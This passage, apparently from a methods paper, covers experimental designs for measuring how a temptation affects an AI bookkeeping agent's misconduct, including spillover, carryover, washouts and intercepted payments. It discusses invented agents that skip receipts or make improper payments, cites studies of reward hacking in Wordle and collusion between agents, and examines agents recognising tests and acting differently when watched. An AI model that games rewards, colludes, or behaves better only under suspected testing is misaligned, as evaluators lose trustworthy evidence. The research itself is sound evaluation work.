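Spillover occurs when the temptation in one tier affects behaviour in another. In a single run, this can happen between accounts in several ways. After a few days in Ash, the agent might write in its memory store that regular suppliers don't need checking, without saying which account it means. It might write a script that approves invoices in bulk and later use it in Birch. If each account has its own sub-agent, one sub-agent can tell another how it gets through its queue so quickly.

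Complete spillover can hide a real effect. If the agent writes its note on day 11 and follows it in every account, all three accounts go from 4% to 22% that day, with no further change in Birch on day 21 or in Cedar on day 31. A model update on day 11 would produce the same pattern, so an analyst would probably reject the notice as an explanation even though it caused the whole rise.

Partial spillover can look like general drift. In an invented example, each account with the notice raises the share by six points in every account without it.

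| Days | Accounts with the notice | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | none | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 11–20 | Ash | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| 21–30 | Ash, Birch | 22% | 22% | 16% |
| 31–40 | all three | 22% | 22% | 22% |

On each account's own start day, the rate rises 18 points in Ash, 12 in Birch and six in Cedar, so the notice seems to be losing its effect. But Cedar's baseline was already climbing, from 4% to 10% to 16%. Extending that trend gives 22% for the last ten days with or without a notice, which is exactly what Cedar recorded.

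Spillover can also make the effect look too big. An agent that saves time by skipping receipts in Ash might spend that time on Birch and Cedar, whose shares would fall from 4% to 2%. The gap between Ash and the waiting accounts would then be 20 points, although the notice raised Ash's share by only 18.

Slocum and colleagues trace the difficulty to a 1975 article by Alan Kazdin and Steven Kopel. A multiple-baseline design requires the treatment to affect only the tier that receives it, but the across-tier comparison requires outside events to affect several tiers at once. Nothing guarantees either, and the first requirement is especially doubtful for an agent with one memory.

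The randomisation test is still valid when there is spillover. Its null hypothesis is that the notice has no effect in any account, including on other accounts. If that is true, there is no spillover, so the false-alarm rate stays within its limit. When the notice does have an effect, spillover can make the test miss it, and makes the difference between accounts a poor measure of its size.

Giving each account its own memory store, folder and context should keep information from crossing between accounts, but experimenters have to check that it does. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Experimenters can log every file and note that the agent reads while working on each account. They can also plant a harmless fact in Ash, such as an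 unusual abbreviation for a supplier's name, and search the work on Birch and Cedar for it. Finding the abbreviation there would prove that information had crossed over, but its absence would not prove that the accounts were separate, because the agent may pass on a shortcut without passing on an abbreviation.

Separating the memories also changes the agent being tested. If the company's working agent has one memory for all its accounts, results from a version with three memories may not apply to it. The spread between accounts may even be what the company most needs to know about. If it plans to post the notice everywhere, it needs to measure the total effect, including any effect one account's notice has on the others.

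### Switchback methods for several units

Technology companies also run switchback experiments on many units at once, such as products or regions. In *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025), the units are products in an online shop. At every time step, a fixed fraction of the products get the new version of, say, their display name, and by the end every product has had the new version for the same number of steps. With four supplier accounts and 40 days, the notice would be up in two accounts each day, and each account would have it for 20 days.

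With this balance, a month-end rush affects accounts with and without the notice on the same day, so it largely cancels out of the comparison. Lasting differences between accounts also largely cancel out, because each account spends half its time in each condition. The method can also handle carryover of a known length by using only days that come late enough in an unbroken stretch of one condition.

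In *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments*, Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues (2026) redraw the random assignment before each period until the treated and untreated units have similar recent results. With tens or hundreds of regions, this makes the estimates more precise. With four accounts, two of them treated, there are only six possible assignments, and swapping the treated and untreated pairs leaves the imbalance unchanged, so a strict balance rule might accept only two. Zeng and colleagues provide an exact test for experiments without carryover. Their version for carryover that lasts one period has a guarantee that holds only as the number of periods grows.

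Neither method corrects for spillover. Both papers assume that each unit's behaviour depends only on its own schedule, and Missault and colleagues state that all their results rely on this assumption. Where it is doubtful, they suggest grouping units that affect each other, such as competing products, and switching each group as a whole. If all the accounts share one memory, they form a single group, and the experimenter again has only one subject and one schedule.

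Another approach is to map which units can affect which and build the map into the analysis. Missault and colleagues say this can give unbiased estimates even when spillover is complicated, if the map is right. For an agent with a shared memory, an accurate map connects every account to every other. The approach would help only if the experimenter could rule out some connections, for instance because the sub-agent for Cedar has never had access to the notes on Ash.

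All these methods switch the condition off as well as on, so unlike staggered starts they depend on behaviour that can go back.

### Three kinds of irreversibility

Reversal can fail because the action cannot be undone, the agent cannot unlearn something it learned, or people outside the experiment have already reacted. Each of these causes problems for different designs.

In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of research on the costs and benefits of agents' actions, Liu and Li (2026) distinguish changes that an agent can compensate for later from irreversible ones. An agent can correct a wrong ledger entry with some extra work, but it can't recover a deleted file that had no copy. They also note that irreversible actions can do disproportionate harm while using very little computing, so they can't be spotted from an agent's bill.

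A reversal design can still work with irreversible actions if the agent has repeated chances to take them. Every bank transfer may be final, but if new invoices arrive each morning, the rate of improper transfers can still fall when the notice is removed. An ABAB design can then measure the notice's effect, although the losses add up. An action the agent can take only once, such as deleting the audit log, is harder to study because once it has happened, there is nothing left to measure in the second baseline.

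An AB design can still provide some evidence from one such event. Suppose the experimenter again draws day 21 from 31 possible start days, and the agent deletes the log on day 23. A start on day 21, 22 or 23 would have put the deletion no more than two days after the start, so the p-value is 3/31, or 0.097. A deletion on day 21 would give 1/31. If the experimenter instead tosses a coin every morning to decide whether the notice is up, a single deletion has a 50% chance of falling on a notice day even if the notice has no effect.

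Learning causes a different problem. An agent that learns on day 12 that nobody checks the receipts still knows this after the notice comes down, so ABAB fails as it does with the pupil who keeps studying after the praise stops. Rapid alternation can still show how much today's notice adds, but it misses the effect of what the agent learned, because that effect is present on days with and without the notice. Staggered starts can show that effect, as long as what the agent learns in Ash doesn't affect its work in Birch.

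Other people's reactions are the hardest to control. If a supplier has come to expect early payment, it keeps emailing to ask for it after the notice comes down, so the agent is under pressure in the second baseline that it wasn't under in the first. Staggered starts work here if each account has its own supplier and manager. If one manager oversees all the accounts and starts expecting fast work everywhere after seeing it in Ash, the effect can spill over to the other accounts through that manager.

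| What cannot be reversed | AB | ABAB | Rapid alternation | Staggered starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action the agent can take only once | Works with a random start day, but provides one event | Fails once the event has happened | Very weak with a single event | Work, with one event per tier |
| What the agent has learned | Works with a random start day | Fails, because a lasting effect looks like no effect | Shows only what today's notice adds | Work if the learning stays within its tier |
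| Other people's reactions | Shows the combined effect of the notice and the reactions | Weak, because the second baseline includes the reactions | Misses reactions that build up slowly | Work if each tier has its own outsiders |

Real cases often combine all three. An improper payment is final, the agent may record that it went through without trouble, and the supplier may expect another. Even correcting a reversible mistake can leave traces, because the agent may remember the correction and the supplier may have noticed the mistake. Liu and Li warn that hidden state, irreversible operations and changes in outside services all limit how closely anyone can replay an agent's past from a text log.

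### Final payments from five accounts

In this invented example, the bookkeeping agent now also pays suppliers, from five accounts called Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Oak. Company rules allow a payment only when a delivery note is on file, but the payment program doesn't enforce the rule, so the agent could make an improper payment on any day. The bank treats every transfer as final. The notice, which offers a high ranking for fast payment, starts in one account on each of days 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, with the order of accounts drawn at random. The run ends on day 40.

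The outcome for each account is the day of its first improper payment. The experimenter ignores later ones because the account is no longer in its original state once the supplier has the money and the agent has a precedent. This discards some information but makes the five accounts comparable.

| Account | Notice starts | First improper payment | Within six days, counting the start day? |
|---|---|---|---|
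| Ash | day 6 | day 8 | yes |
| Birch | day 12 | day 20 | no |
| Cedar | day 18 | day 21 | yes |
| Elm | day 24 | day 24 | yes |
| Oak | day 30 | day 33 | yes |

In the table, the average delay between the notice and the first improper payment is 3.2 days. This average can't be the test statistic because it is the same in all 120 orders. Whichever account gets which start, the five payment days add up to 106 and the five start days add up to 90.

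Instead, the experimenter decides before the run to count hits, meaning accounts in which the first improper payment falls within six days of the start. The actual order has four hits. The experimenter then keeps the payment days fixed and counts the hits for each of the 120 possible orders. Only one other order has four, which is the order that swaps Birch and Cedar. None has five, because the payments in Birch and Cedar both fall between days 18 and 23 and only one account can start on day 18. The p-value is 2/120, or 0.017.

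If Oak had reached day 40 without an improper payment, the experimenter would know only that its first improper payment would have come later, if at all. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Animal studies have them too. In *The performance of cleaner wrasse, Labroides dimidiatus, in a reversal learning task*, researchers gave fish at most 100 trials to learn a task and analysed the results with survival methods, which can include fish that hadn't learned it by then. The randomisation test can include Oak as an account that scores no hit under any order. The actual order would then score three hits. Four of the 120 orders, including the actual one, would score at least that many, so the p-value would be 0.033.

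The six-day window gives every account the same exposure. Ash had the notice for 35 days and Oak for only 11, so comparing only how many accounts had an improper payment by the end would be misleading.

Accounts that never have an improper payment weaken the test surprisingly little. If only two accounts respond, both within their windows, and the other three never have an improper payment, six of the 120 possible orders fit the results equally well, so the p-value is exactly 0.05. Suppose each account has a 50% chance of responding within its window and otherwise has no improper payments. The test's power is then 81%, the chance that at least two accounts respond.

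That figure assumes that the agent makes no improper payments without the notice. Suppose the agent makes ten payments a day in each account, and 1% of them are improper even in baseline. Oak has 290 payments before its notice starts on day 30, and the chance that all of them are proper is about 5%. Its first improper payment will therefore almost always come before the notice and can't show whether the notice had an effect. Even if only one payment in 1,000 is improper, all five accounts will get through baseline without an improper payment in only 43% of experiments. First-event outcomes therefore suit misconduct that is very rare without the temptation, and the daily share of improper payments is a better measure when misconduct is more common.

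A change in the agent's speed can also create a false effect, as it would in a simple count of skipped receipts. If 1% of payments are improper with or without the notice, but the notice makes the agent send 15 payments a day instead of 10, the chance of at least one improper payment in six days rises from 45% to 60%. The experimenter can avoid this by releasing the same number of invoices every day.

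Spillover could ruin the experiment. Suppose the agent makes its first improper payment in Ash on day 8, notes that nobody objected, and does the same in the other four accounts by day 11. All five payments fall in the first window, so under every possible order the account that starts on day 6 is the only hit, and the p-value is 1. The notice in Ash may have caused all five payments, but the order of the starts can't show it. If the experimenter had also drawn the first start day at random, the date of the cluster would provide some evidence, as in the AB design.

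### Intercepting the payment

Nobody should let an agent give away real money just to measure how soon it will do so. The experimenter can put a filter between the agent and the bank that blocks improper payments and records them as attempts. Since no money leaves the company, the experimenter can observe an otherwise irreversible action repeatedly, which makes an ABAB design possible again. However, whatever the agent learns in one phase still carries over to the next.

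It is hard to choose what the agent should see after the filter blocks a payment. If the filter returns an error message, the agent may stop trying or look for another way to pay, and in either case its later behaviour is partly a response to the filter. If the filter reports success, the agent may check the account balance and find that it hasn't changed, or a supplier may write to ask where the money is. A missing audit log is easier to fake than a payment, because the program can hide the file from the agent and keep a copy, while a payment involves a bank and a supplier whose records should agree.

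If a payment has no effect, the agent might assume a technical fault and try again. One improper payment might then appear as three attempts, so the experimenter should count invoices, not attempts. The agent could also infer that someone planted the situation to observe it, which is known as test recognition. Some agents might then follow the rules more strictly, while others might take less care because the money isn't real, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

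If the filter catches only improper payments, the agent will have enough evidence after a few days to work out which payments someone is watching, because proper payments reduce the balance and bring a thank-you from the supplier, while improper ones do neither. All payments should therefore have the same visible results for the agent. One way to do this is to use suppliers that the experimenter controls, so that every payment arrives, the balance falls and the supplier sends a receipt. This works well in a simulated company but not with the company's real suppliers.

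The experimenter can also hold every payment, proper or improper, until after the last window closes on day 35. If the suppliers normally wait 60 days for their money, they will have no reason to complain. The agent will see the same pending status on every payment it sends. The delay has to be the same before and after each notice starts, or the experimenter will have changed both the notice and the delay at once.

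The first attempt in each account comes before any interception in that account, but it may come after interceptions in others. If the agent notices that its payment from Ash did not go through on day 8, and therefore makes no improper payments from the other four accounts, the experiment ends with a single hit. This gives a p-value of 24/120, or 0.2, however strongly the notice affected the agent.

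## Controlled experiments on memory and carryover

When a temptation still affects an agent after it is removed, the second baseline of a reversal design measures that effect along with the agent's ordinary behaviour. Several researchers have measured such carryover directly by changing what an agent had experienced or remembered and then testing the agent. Most of them studied skill or the style of the agent's advice, so we can't tell from their figures how long a planted temptation would keep affecting the bookkeeping agent.

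### An edited self-description

Some agents read a short description of their own character and working style before every task. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, edited such a description, let the agent accumulate memories, and then restored the original. Under the original description, the agent was to give careful, thorough answers, ask clarifying questions and be open about what it didn't know. Under the edited version, it was to give quick, decisive recommendations with as few caveats as possible.

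During the memory phase, the agent received five messages from a user who wanted speed. One asked it to remember that speed and momentum mattered more to the team than completeness. The agent's software decided which of these exchanges to store. The agent then gave advice on five tasks, including an urgent security patch and an odd-looking payment just below the amount that triggers a manual check. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the agent's answers, and GPT-4.1 scored them from 1 to 7.

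| Condition | Description | Memory | Edited-style trait | Action bias | Thoroughness | Uncertainty awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | original | none | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | edited | none | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Edit with memory | edited | kept | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Restored | original | kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The trait score measures how closely an answer matches the edited style. After the restoration, it fell only from 7.0 to 5.4, so the share of the change that remained was

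(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Tallam calls this a hysteresis ratio, after the term physicists use when a system's state depends on its history. The ratio is 0.65 for action bias and 0.94 for both thoroughness and uncertainty awareness, so the share that persists varies considerably by measure. The judge also rated how well each answer fitted the description in force at the time. This score was 7.0 in the other three conditions and 3.6 after the restoration.

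The experiment resembles the first three phases of a reversal design, but its control was a separate condition rather than an earlier phase of the same run. A real second baseline would come after days of careful work, and the agent's records of that work might lead it back to its old habits.

The numbers are also rough. Every average in the table is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if each of five tasks received one whole-number score. If so, a one-point change on a single task in the restored condition would move the ratio by 0.04. Tallam gives no margin of error for the ratio. The edited description alone pushed the trait score to 7, the top of the scale, so the scale couldn't register any further increase from the memory. The judge also saw which description was in force when it scored each answer, which could have biased its scores.

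The content of the memory is a bigger problem. The user had asked for fast answers with few caveats, so an agent that still gives them after its original description is restored may be doing what the user wanted. It might have done the same if nobody had ever edited its description. To test this, Tallam would have needed a fifth condition in which the agent received the same five messages under the original description. The equivalent mistake with the bookkeeping agent would be to have a manager email it about speed throughout the temptation phase, leave the emails in its memory, and attribute all the later shortcuts to the notice.

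### A pilot without a judge

In April 2026, Tallam ran a pilot that replaced the judge with two measures of distance from the control answer, one for wording and one for meaning. The pilot ran ten tasks three times each on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-4o-mini, the distance in meaning after the restoration was on average 78% of what it had been with the edited description and the memory. For Claude Haiku, it was 80%. The corresponding figures for wording were 92% and 95%.

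These figures can't show that the edit had any effect that lasted after the original description was restored, even though they look like a strong replication. The memory in the pilot was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance. The restored agent received the original description plus those 50 items, which is exactly what an agent whose description had never changed would have received. The pilot therefore measured how much the extra items change an answer. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate lasting effects of memory from a general sensitivity to any change in context.

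The length of the answers supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o-mini's control answers averaged 1,580 characters, and its answers after the restoration averaged 575. The 50 stored answers were brief, and the model may have copied their style.

Tallam planned a larger study of 2,700 answers with two further conditions. One restores the original description and clears the memory, while the other replaces the memory with irrelevant text of the same length. The study was still a plan in the May 2026 version of the paper, and two searches found no published results. The irrelevant-text condition will be more useful, because an agent with the original description and an empty memory receives the same input as the control and can differ from it only by random variation. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) already uses a control like the irrelevant text, padding prompts that contain no memory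 so that all prompts are equally long.

### Old memories in a new task

In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) moved agents from one simulated world to another. Some had spent time on a simulated social network, and others had worked and traded in a simulated economy. The researchers then tested them for biases in judgement without clearing their memories, and compared their scores with those of agents with empty memories. They ran the experiment three times with GPT-4o-mini.

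Agents from the social network preferred immediate rewards more strongly and favoured their own group more. Those from the economy became more attached to things they already owned, but less averse to losses and less prone to judge from successful cases alone. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that the social network's effects came from quick reactions online and the economy's from repeated gains and losses. This is plausible, but they didn't test either explanation.

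The two groups had different histories, but both carried memories into the test. If any long block of extra text had the same effect, they should have shifted in the same way. Their different shifts are therefore better evidence than Tallam's pilot that the content of a memory matters. However, the researchers tested many biases at once, which makes a chance difference more likely. The agents also never returned to their first world, so the experiment could not show whether the shifts would fade.

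In another experiment, the agents alternated between a stock market and the social network, where people were discussing Amazon's new physical shops. Compared with agents that only traded, they submitted 6.1% more orders to buy a technology stock and 8.5% fewer orders to sell it. Some also began posting about Amazon's shares. An experimenter who used the market and the network as two tiers of a multiple-baseline design would have to account for this spillover.

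Kuroki and colleagues studied judgement biases, not misconduct, and gave their agents no rules to break. A stronger preference for immediate rewards could still plausibly make an agent more willing to take shortcuts.

### A probe that leaves no memory

Measuring an agent repeatedly can change it, because it may remember the earlier measurements. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent the same task, the probe, at intervals during a long series of other tasks. It avoids the problem by letting only the other tasks update the agent's memory. Any change in the probe score must therefore come from the other tasks or from chance.

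The researchers also controlled the history between probes. To find out which tasks help or interfere with others, they showed a model one task as a worked example and checked whether it then did better or worse on another. They repeated this with three models and required the same result from at least two. This let them build histories in which 70% of the tasks should help with the probe, and others in which 70% should interfere.

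Each series began with a probe, followed by five helpful tasks and a second probe, whose score served as the reference point. The agent then did 100 more tasks, with a probe after every 6 to 12 of them. Yang and colleagues tested eight memory systems, all running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some looked up transcripts of old tasks, while others stored general rules or reusable skills. Each type of history had 50 series of programming tasks and 50 of tasks using online tools, and the researchers ran each series five times.

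On the programming tasks, all eight systems ended below the reference point after mostly interfering histories. The drop ranged from 0.80 percentage points for AutoSkill, which stores skills, to 14.28 for BGE-M3 RAG, which retrieves the most similar old transcripts. Five of the eight also fell below it after mostly helpful histories. Ordinary work can evidently shift an agent's performance even when it should help, so an experimenter can't assume that performance will stay level during a long baseline phase.

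A shorter experiment comes closer to a reversal. The agent did the probe three times, with five tasks between each probe and the next. Each set of five was either all helpful or all interfering. When the first set was helpful, all eight systems improved on the second probe. When the tasks then switched from helpful to interfering, five systems lost part of their gain. When they switched from interfering to helpful, seven of the eight recovered. Yang and colleagues conclude that the most recent experience matters most.

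That recovery doesn't show that the earlier effect had faded, because the helpful tasks may have counteracted it. Hall and colleagues created the same problem when they reversed the incentive in their classroom. Yang and colleagues would have had to follow the interfering tasks with neutral ones to see whether the interference fades on its own.

Their measure of forgetting averages only the falls below the reference point and counts every rise as zero, so an agent whose score merely fluctuates will appear to forget. On mostly helpful programming histories, HippoRAG-v2, another retrieval system, had an average fall of 5.32 points and an average rise of 10.31, so overall it improved by about five points. The ordinary signed difference would be safer in a study of misconduct.

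All of this concerns skill, but the probe could be adapted to temptation. Every few days, the bookkeeping agent could handle the same batch of test invoices with the notice up, and the software could then discard everything the agent had stored or written during the batch. The experimenter would see how the agent's response to the notice changed over the run, without the agent remembering earlier probes. This would work only if the software could also discard all the consequences, so the batch couldn't include payments to real suppliers.

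### When the outcome is misconduct

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closer to testing temptation. Models played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, while keeping their memory of earlier games. The solution was hidden where a model could find it, and looking it up counted as a hack. Models often played several games before their first hack, and they hacked more often after that.

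The study describes hacking as "addictive", but a high rate after a first hack doesn't prove that the first one caused the rest. Suppose half of all runs never hack and the other half hack in 80% of their games, regardless of what they remember. The overall rate would be 40%, but the rate after a first hack would be 80%, because only runs in the second group have a first hack. A causal test would have to remove the memory of the first hack from a randomly chosen half of the runs that had one.

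*Sticky Collusion* changed what the agents remembered after the experimenters silently stopped the reward for colluding. In one test with GPT-6 Luna, each agent could remember only the last five episodes, so episodes from the rewarded period dropped out of memory one by one. The experimenters counted collusion in six of the first 25 episodes after the reward stopped (five from each of five starting histories) and in none of the next 25.

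With this short memory, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. More recent episodes in which the pair had colluded without a reward did not sustain the collusion. Five histories of one model are limited evidence, but this experiment resembles a withdrawn temptation more closely than any of the experiments on skill do, because it measured misconduct and the experimenters removed the incentive.

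### How carryover shrinks an ABAB contrast

The following example uses invented rates and borrows Tallam's ratio purely for illustration. Nobody has measured what share of a planted temptation's effect persists.

Suppose that a notice raises the rate of skipped receipts from 4% to 20%, and that 0.68 of the 16-point rise remains after the notice comes down. The second baseline would then be

4 + 0.68 × 16 = 14.9%.

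The table shows this case next to two others.

| Phase | No carryover | 0.68 remains, second notice brings the rate back to 20% | 0.68 remains, second notice adds another 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| First temptation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second baseline | 4% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Second temptation | 20% | 20% | 30.9% |
| Average temptation rate minus average baseline rate | 16 points | 10.6 points | 16 points |

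Carryover removes about a third of the apparent effect in the middle column. If the true rise is d and a share h of it persists, the contrast is d × (1 − h/2). With full persistence, the contrast would still be half the true effect, but all of it would come from the first change, so the record would be no better than an AB design.

The reversal also becomes much harder to detect. At 50 invoices a day and ten days per phase, the first rise of 16 points is about eight times its standard error. The fall after the notice comes down is only 5.1 points, about twice its standard error, so random variation could easily obscure it.

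The right-hand column is more misleading because the contrast is exactly 16 points and looks unbiased, but the agent finishes the experiment skipping nearly a third of its receipts. An experimenter who reported only the average difference would miss this.

These figures assume that the carryover stays constant for the whole phase. If it halved every day instead, starting from the same 10.9 points, the second baseline would average 6.2%. Leaving out the first three days would lower that average to 4.4%. A washout can therefore work very well, but only if the carryover fades.

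### What each washout removes

Each kind of washout reaches only some of the places where a notice's effects can persist.

| Washout | What it removes | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Effects that depend on recent text or recent events | Lasting notes, scripts, other people's expectations |
| Clearing the context | The recent conversation and the examples in it | The memory store, files, other people's expectations |
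| Deleting memories | The selected notes | Summaries based on those notes, scripts, the current context |
| Restoring files | Changed scripts, settings and records | The memory store, the current context, messages already sent |

#### Waiting

How long to wait depends on how the agent's memory works. *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs, including agents that see their entire history, their last six records, or the six most relevant records. The notice soon drops out of a six-record window, as it did with the short memory in *Sticky Collusion*, but it never drops out of a full history. Retrieval by relevance is especially awkward for a reversal design, because an old record of the notice may not be retrieved during the second baseline but then be retrieved when the notice is reintroduced.

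A distraction may end a text's influence even while the text is still in the context window. In *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) taught 17 models new rules and associations, inserted unrelated or misleading exchanges, and then tested whether the models still acted on what they had learned. The best model scored 65.3% overall. Some failures may have occurred because a model never learned the lesson, so the scores can't be used to calculate a waiting time. The tests were also short, at around 500 tokens.

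A stored note can also change while the experimenter waits. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed memories through repeated rounds of summarising and found that dates shifted and that uncertain or planned events were rewritten as established facts. In one case, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. Similarly, the bookkeeping agent might write that it *could* skip receipts from regular suppliers, and a few rounds of summarising might turn this into a statement that it does skip them. A longer wait would then strengthen the carryover.

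#### Clearing the context

Starting a new session removes the conversation, but the agent still reads its notes. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured how much a single note can affect a later session's choice. In 256 invented work situations, a model read about an earlier run that had used the more reliable of two tools and had succeeded or failed by chance, then wrote itself a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model saw the tools' full records, the result of the previous run and one stored note, and chose a tool for the next run.

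In an experiment with a preregistered analysis, Nakayashiki tested 11 models and collected about 90,000 answers. After a chance failure, sessions given the lesson from that failure chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for sessions given an irrelevant note. The effect of chance clearly carried over to the next session in six models. For the other five, Nakayashiki could rule out an effect of ten percentage points or more.

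The outcome was a poor decision rather than misconduct, but the result suggests that in any reversal design, a second baseline that matches the first is weaker evidence against carryover than it seems. When the fresh session read the same lesson after a report that the previous run had *succeeded*, it chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The lesson had almost no effect until the situation it described came up again. A note about the notice could work the same way. The second baseline would return to 4%, the experimenter would conclude that nothing had carried over, and the agent would cut corners faster when the notice reappeared.

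Clearing the context can also disrupt the agent's work. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent checked 64 files in 16 phases while its software compressed the conversation 138 times. Ten facts in a separate memory store survived, and the agent got them all right at the end. Its plan for the task, which existed only in the conversation, deteriorated badly. The agent skipped two phases and eventually said it was on "Phase 52". If the bookkeeping agent made more mistakes after a clearing, some of the skipped receipts might be due to confusion. The experimenter should therefore clear the context at every change of phase, including the change from baseline to temptation, so that the disruption affects both conditions equally.

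#### Deleting memories

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) varied the share of biased memories in an agent's store from 0% to 100% and found that even a small share could degrade the agent's use of tools almost as much as the maximum. The measure subtracts the degradation that neutral memories cause, so it doesn't merely reflect the extra text. If this also holds for notes about shortcuts, a washout that deletes nine of ten relevant notes may leave most of the carryover in place.

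The agent may also have used its notes to make other things, such as a summary of several days or a script. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a method that follows recorded links between memories and removes or rebuilds whatever came from a deleted item. It also describes a benchmark that distinguishes between influence remaining in a model's parameters, its memory and its tools. For an agent whose parameters stay fixed, the memory and the tools are the places to check.

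Deleting memory is itself an intervention, and its effects can be unexpected. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) studied robots that keep a memory between attempts. Clearing outdated records in one task made no detectable difference. In another test, a system succeeded in 10.2% of attempts with its memory and 18.4% without it. Replacing a memory with one containing a different fact had no clear effect beyond that of replacing it with one containing the same fact. For the bookkeeping agent, these results suggest deleting an equal number of notes unrelated to the notice as a control. If the skipping rate falls just as much, the content of the notes about the notice did not cause the original drop.

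#### Restoring files

Some carryover is in the agent's scripts and settings rather than its context or notes. The agent can keep using a bulk-approval script from the temptation phase without remembering why it wrote it. Restoring the folder to its state on day 10 removes the script, but it also removes ten days of legitimate work, including ledger entries for invoices that suppliers know the company has approved. It is usually better to restore only the scripts and settings and keep the business records. The experimenter then has to decide which files count as settings, preferably before seeing how the agent behaves.

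Restoring an agent's resources doesn't guarantee that its earlier behaviour will return either. *CrystalMem* (2026) cut an agent's memory allowance to a quarter, returned it to its original size, and measured how far performance still fell short. Restoring the allowance doesn't recover notes the agent deleted to fit the smaller one. The study concerns skill, but an experimenter who shrinks the memory as a washout would face the same problem.

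### Whether a reset agent is still the same subject

The obvious objection to a reset is that it removes part of the history that made the run worth studying. An experimenter who wipes the agent's context, files and memory has ended one run and begun another, so comparing behavior before and after the reset means comparing two runs. In Tallam's planned clear-memory condition, for example, the model's input after the reset would be identical to that of an agent that had never done anything.

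The objection is right about a complete wipe but has less force against a selective one. If the experimenter deletes three notes about the notice and keeps 20 days of work, the agent still has nearly everything that distinguished it from a fresh copy. The experimenter can claim to have measured how the notice affects an agent with this work history and without those three notes, but should state in the report that this is a narrower claim than one about the untouched run.

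The experimenter can also measure both instead of choosing. After the notice comes down, the agent works through a baseline with its memory intact. The experimenter then deletes the notes about the notice and continues the baseline. If the rate of skipped receipts is 14.9% before the deletion and 4% after it, the notes were probably responsible for the carryover. The evidence would be much stronger if the rate rose again when the notes were restored. This sequence is itself a reversal design, with the notes as the condition, and it helps explain the carryover. The company will want to know about carryover anyway if it plans to withdraw its ranking scheme and hopes that the shortcuts will stop.

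This reply is limited because removing the notes doesn't undo what they led the agent to do, such as writing a script or making a promise to a supplier. If the rate remains at 14.9%, the experimenter can't conclude that memory never mattered, because the notes may still be affecting the rate through those earlier actions.

### Test recognition after repeated exposures

Repeated phases give an agent more chances to work out that someone is testing it. The notice appears, disappears and comes back, while nothing else in the company changes on those dates. An agent that keeps notes can compare its first exposure with its second. A washout may add to its suspicion, for instance if a colleague refers to an email that the agent can no longer find.

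The resulting error can look like a loss of interest in the offer. Suppose the bookkeeping agent skips 20% of receipts when it believes the notice, but only 4% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test on 10% of days in the first temptation phase, it skips 18.4% of receipts on average. If it suspects a test on half the days in the second, the average drops to 12%. An experimenter would think the temptation was wearing off, when the agent would still respond as strongly to a genuine offer. The company would therefore underestimate the danger.

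A new temptation can help tell the two explanations apart. An agent that is merely bored with the ranking should still respond to a cash bonus, while one that suspects a test may distrust the bonus as well. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the agent might care more about one kind of reward than the other.

Suspicion is difficult to measure directly. The experimenter can search the agent's notes and written reasoning for remarks about tests, but the agent may act on a suspicion it never writes down, or mention a possible test and then behave as before. Asking the agent puts the idea of a test into its context and could affect every later phase. It is safer to ask a saved copy and then discard it, which keeps the question and answer out of the main run. Asking only at the end of the run is simpler, but it can't show when the suspicion began.

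The experiments by Tallam, Kuroki and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure test recognition, so they can't show whether it grows with each exposure in one continuous run. The probe in PATH-Bench blocks one way it could grow, because an agent that stores nothing from a probe can't notice that the same task keeps returning. The agent can still recognise a single probe as artificial, which would lower the rate of misconduct on every occasion but wouldn't by itself create a trend.

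## Controlled experiments that randomise within runs or restore saved states

A washout is meant to return an agent to its state before the temptation. With a software agent, an experimenter can avoid relying on a washout in two ways. The first is to randomise whether the temptation is present at each of the agent's decisions, so that one run contains hundreds of small comparisons instead of the three changes in an ABAB record. The second is to save the agent and its environment, continue from the saved copy both with and without the temptation, and compare the results.

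### A coin toss at every decision

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise interventions within short agent runs. They specify in advance which moments are eligible, such as every time the agent proposes to use a tool. At each eligible moment, the software records the proposed action and the history so far, intervenes with a probability of one half, and lets the agent continue. An earlier intervention can change what the agent does later, and even how many eligible moments the run contains, but each random choice of whether to intervene is independent of everything before it.

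The design for randomising within runs comes from micro-randomised trials, which health researchers use to improve phone apps. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, give the example of Drink Less, an app meant to reduce harmful drinking. In the app's trial, researchers repeatedly chose at random whether to send a participant a message, and mainly wanted to know whether the participant then opened the app. An outcome like this, measured soon after each random choice, is called a proximal outcome.

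For outcomes that either happen or don't, Lin and Qian define the effect of a message as

log [ P(opens the app, message now) / P(opens the app, no message now) ].

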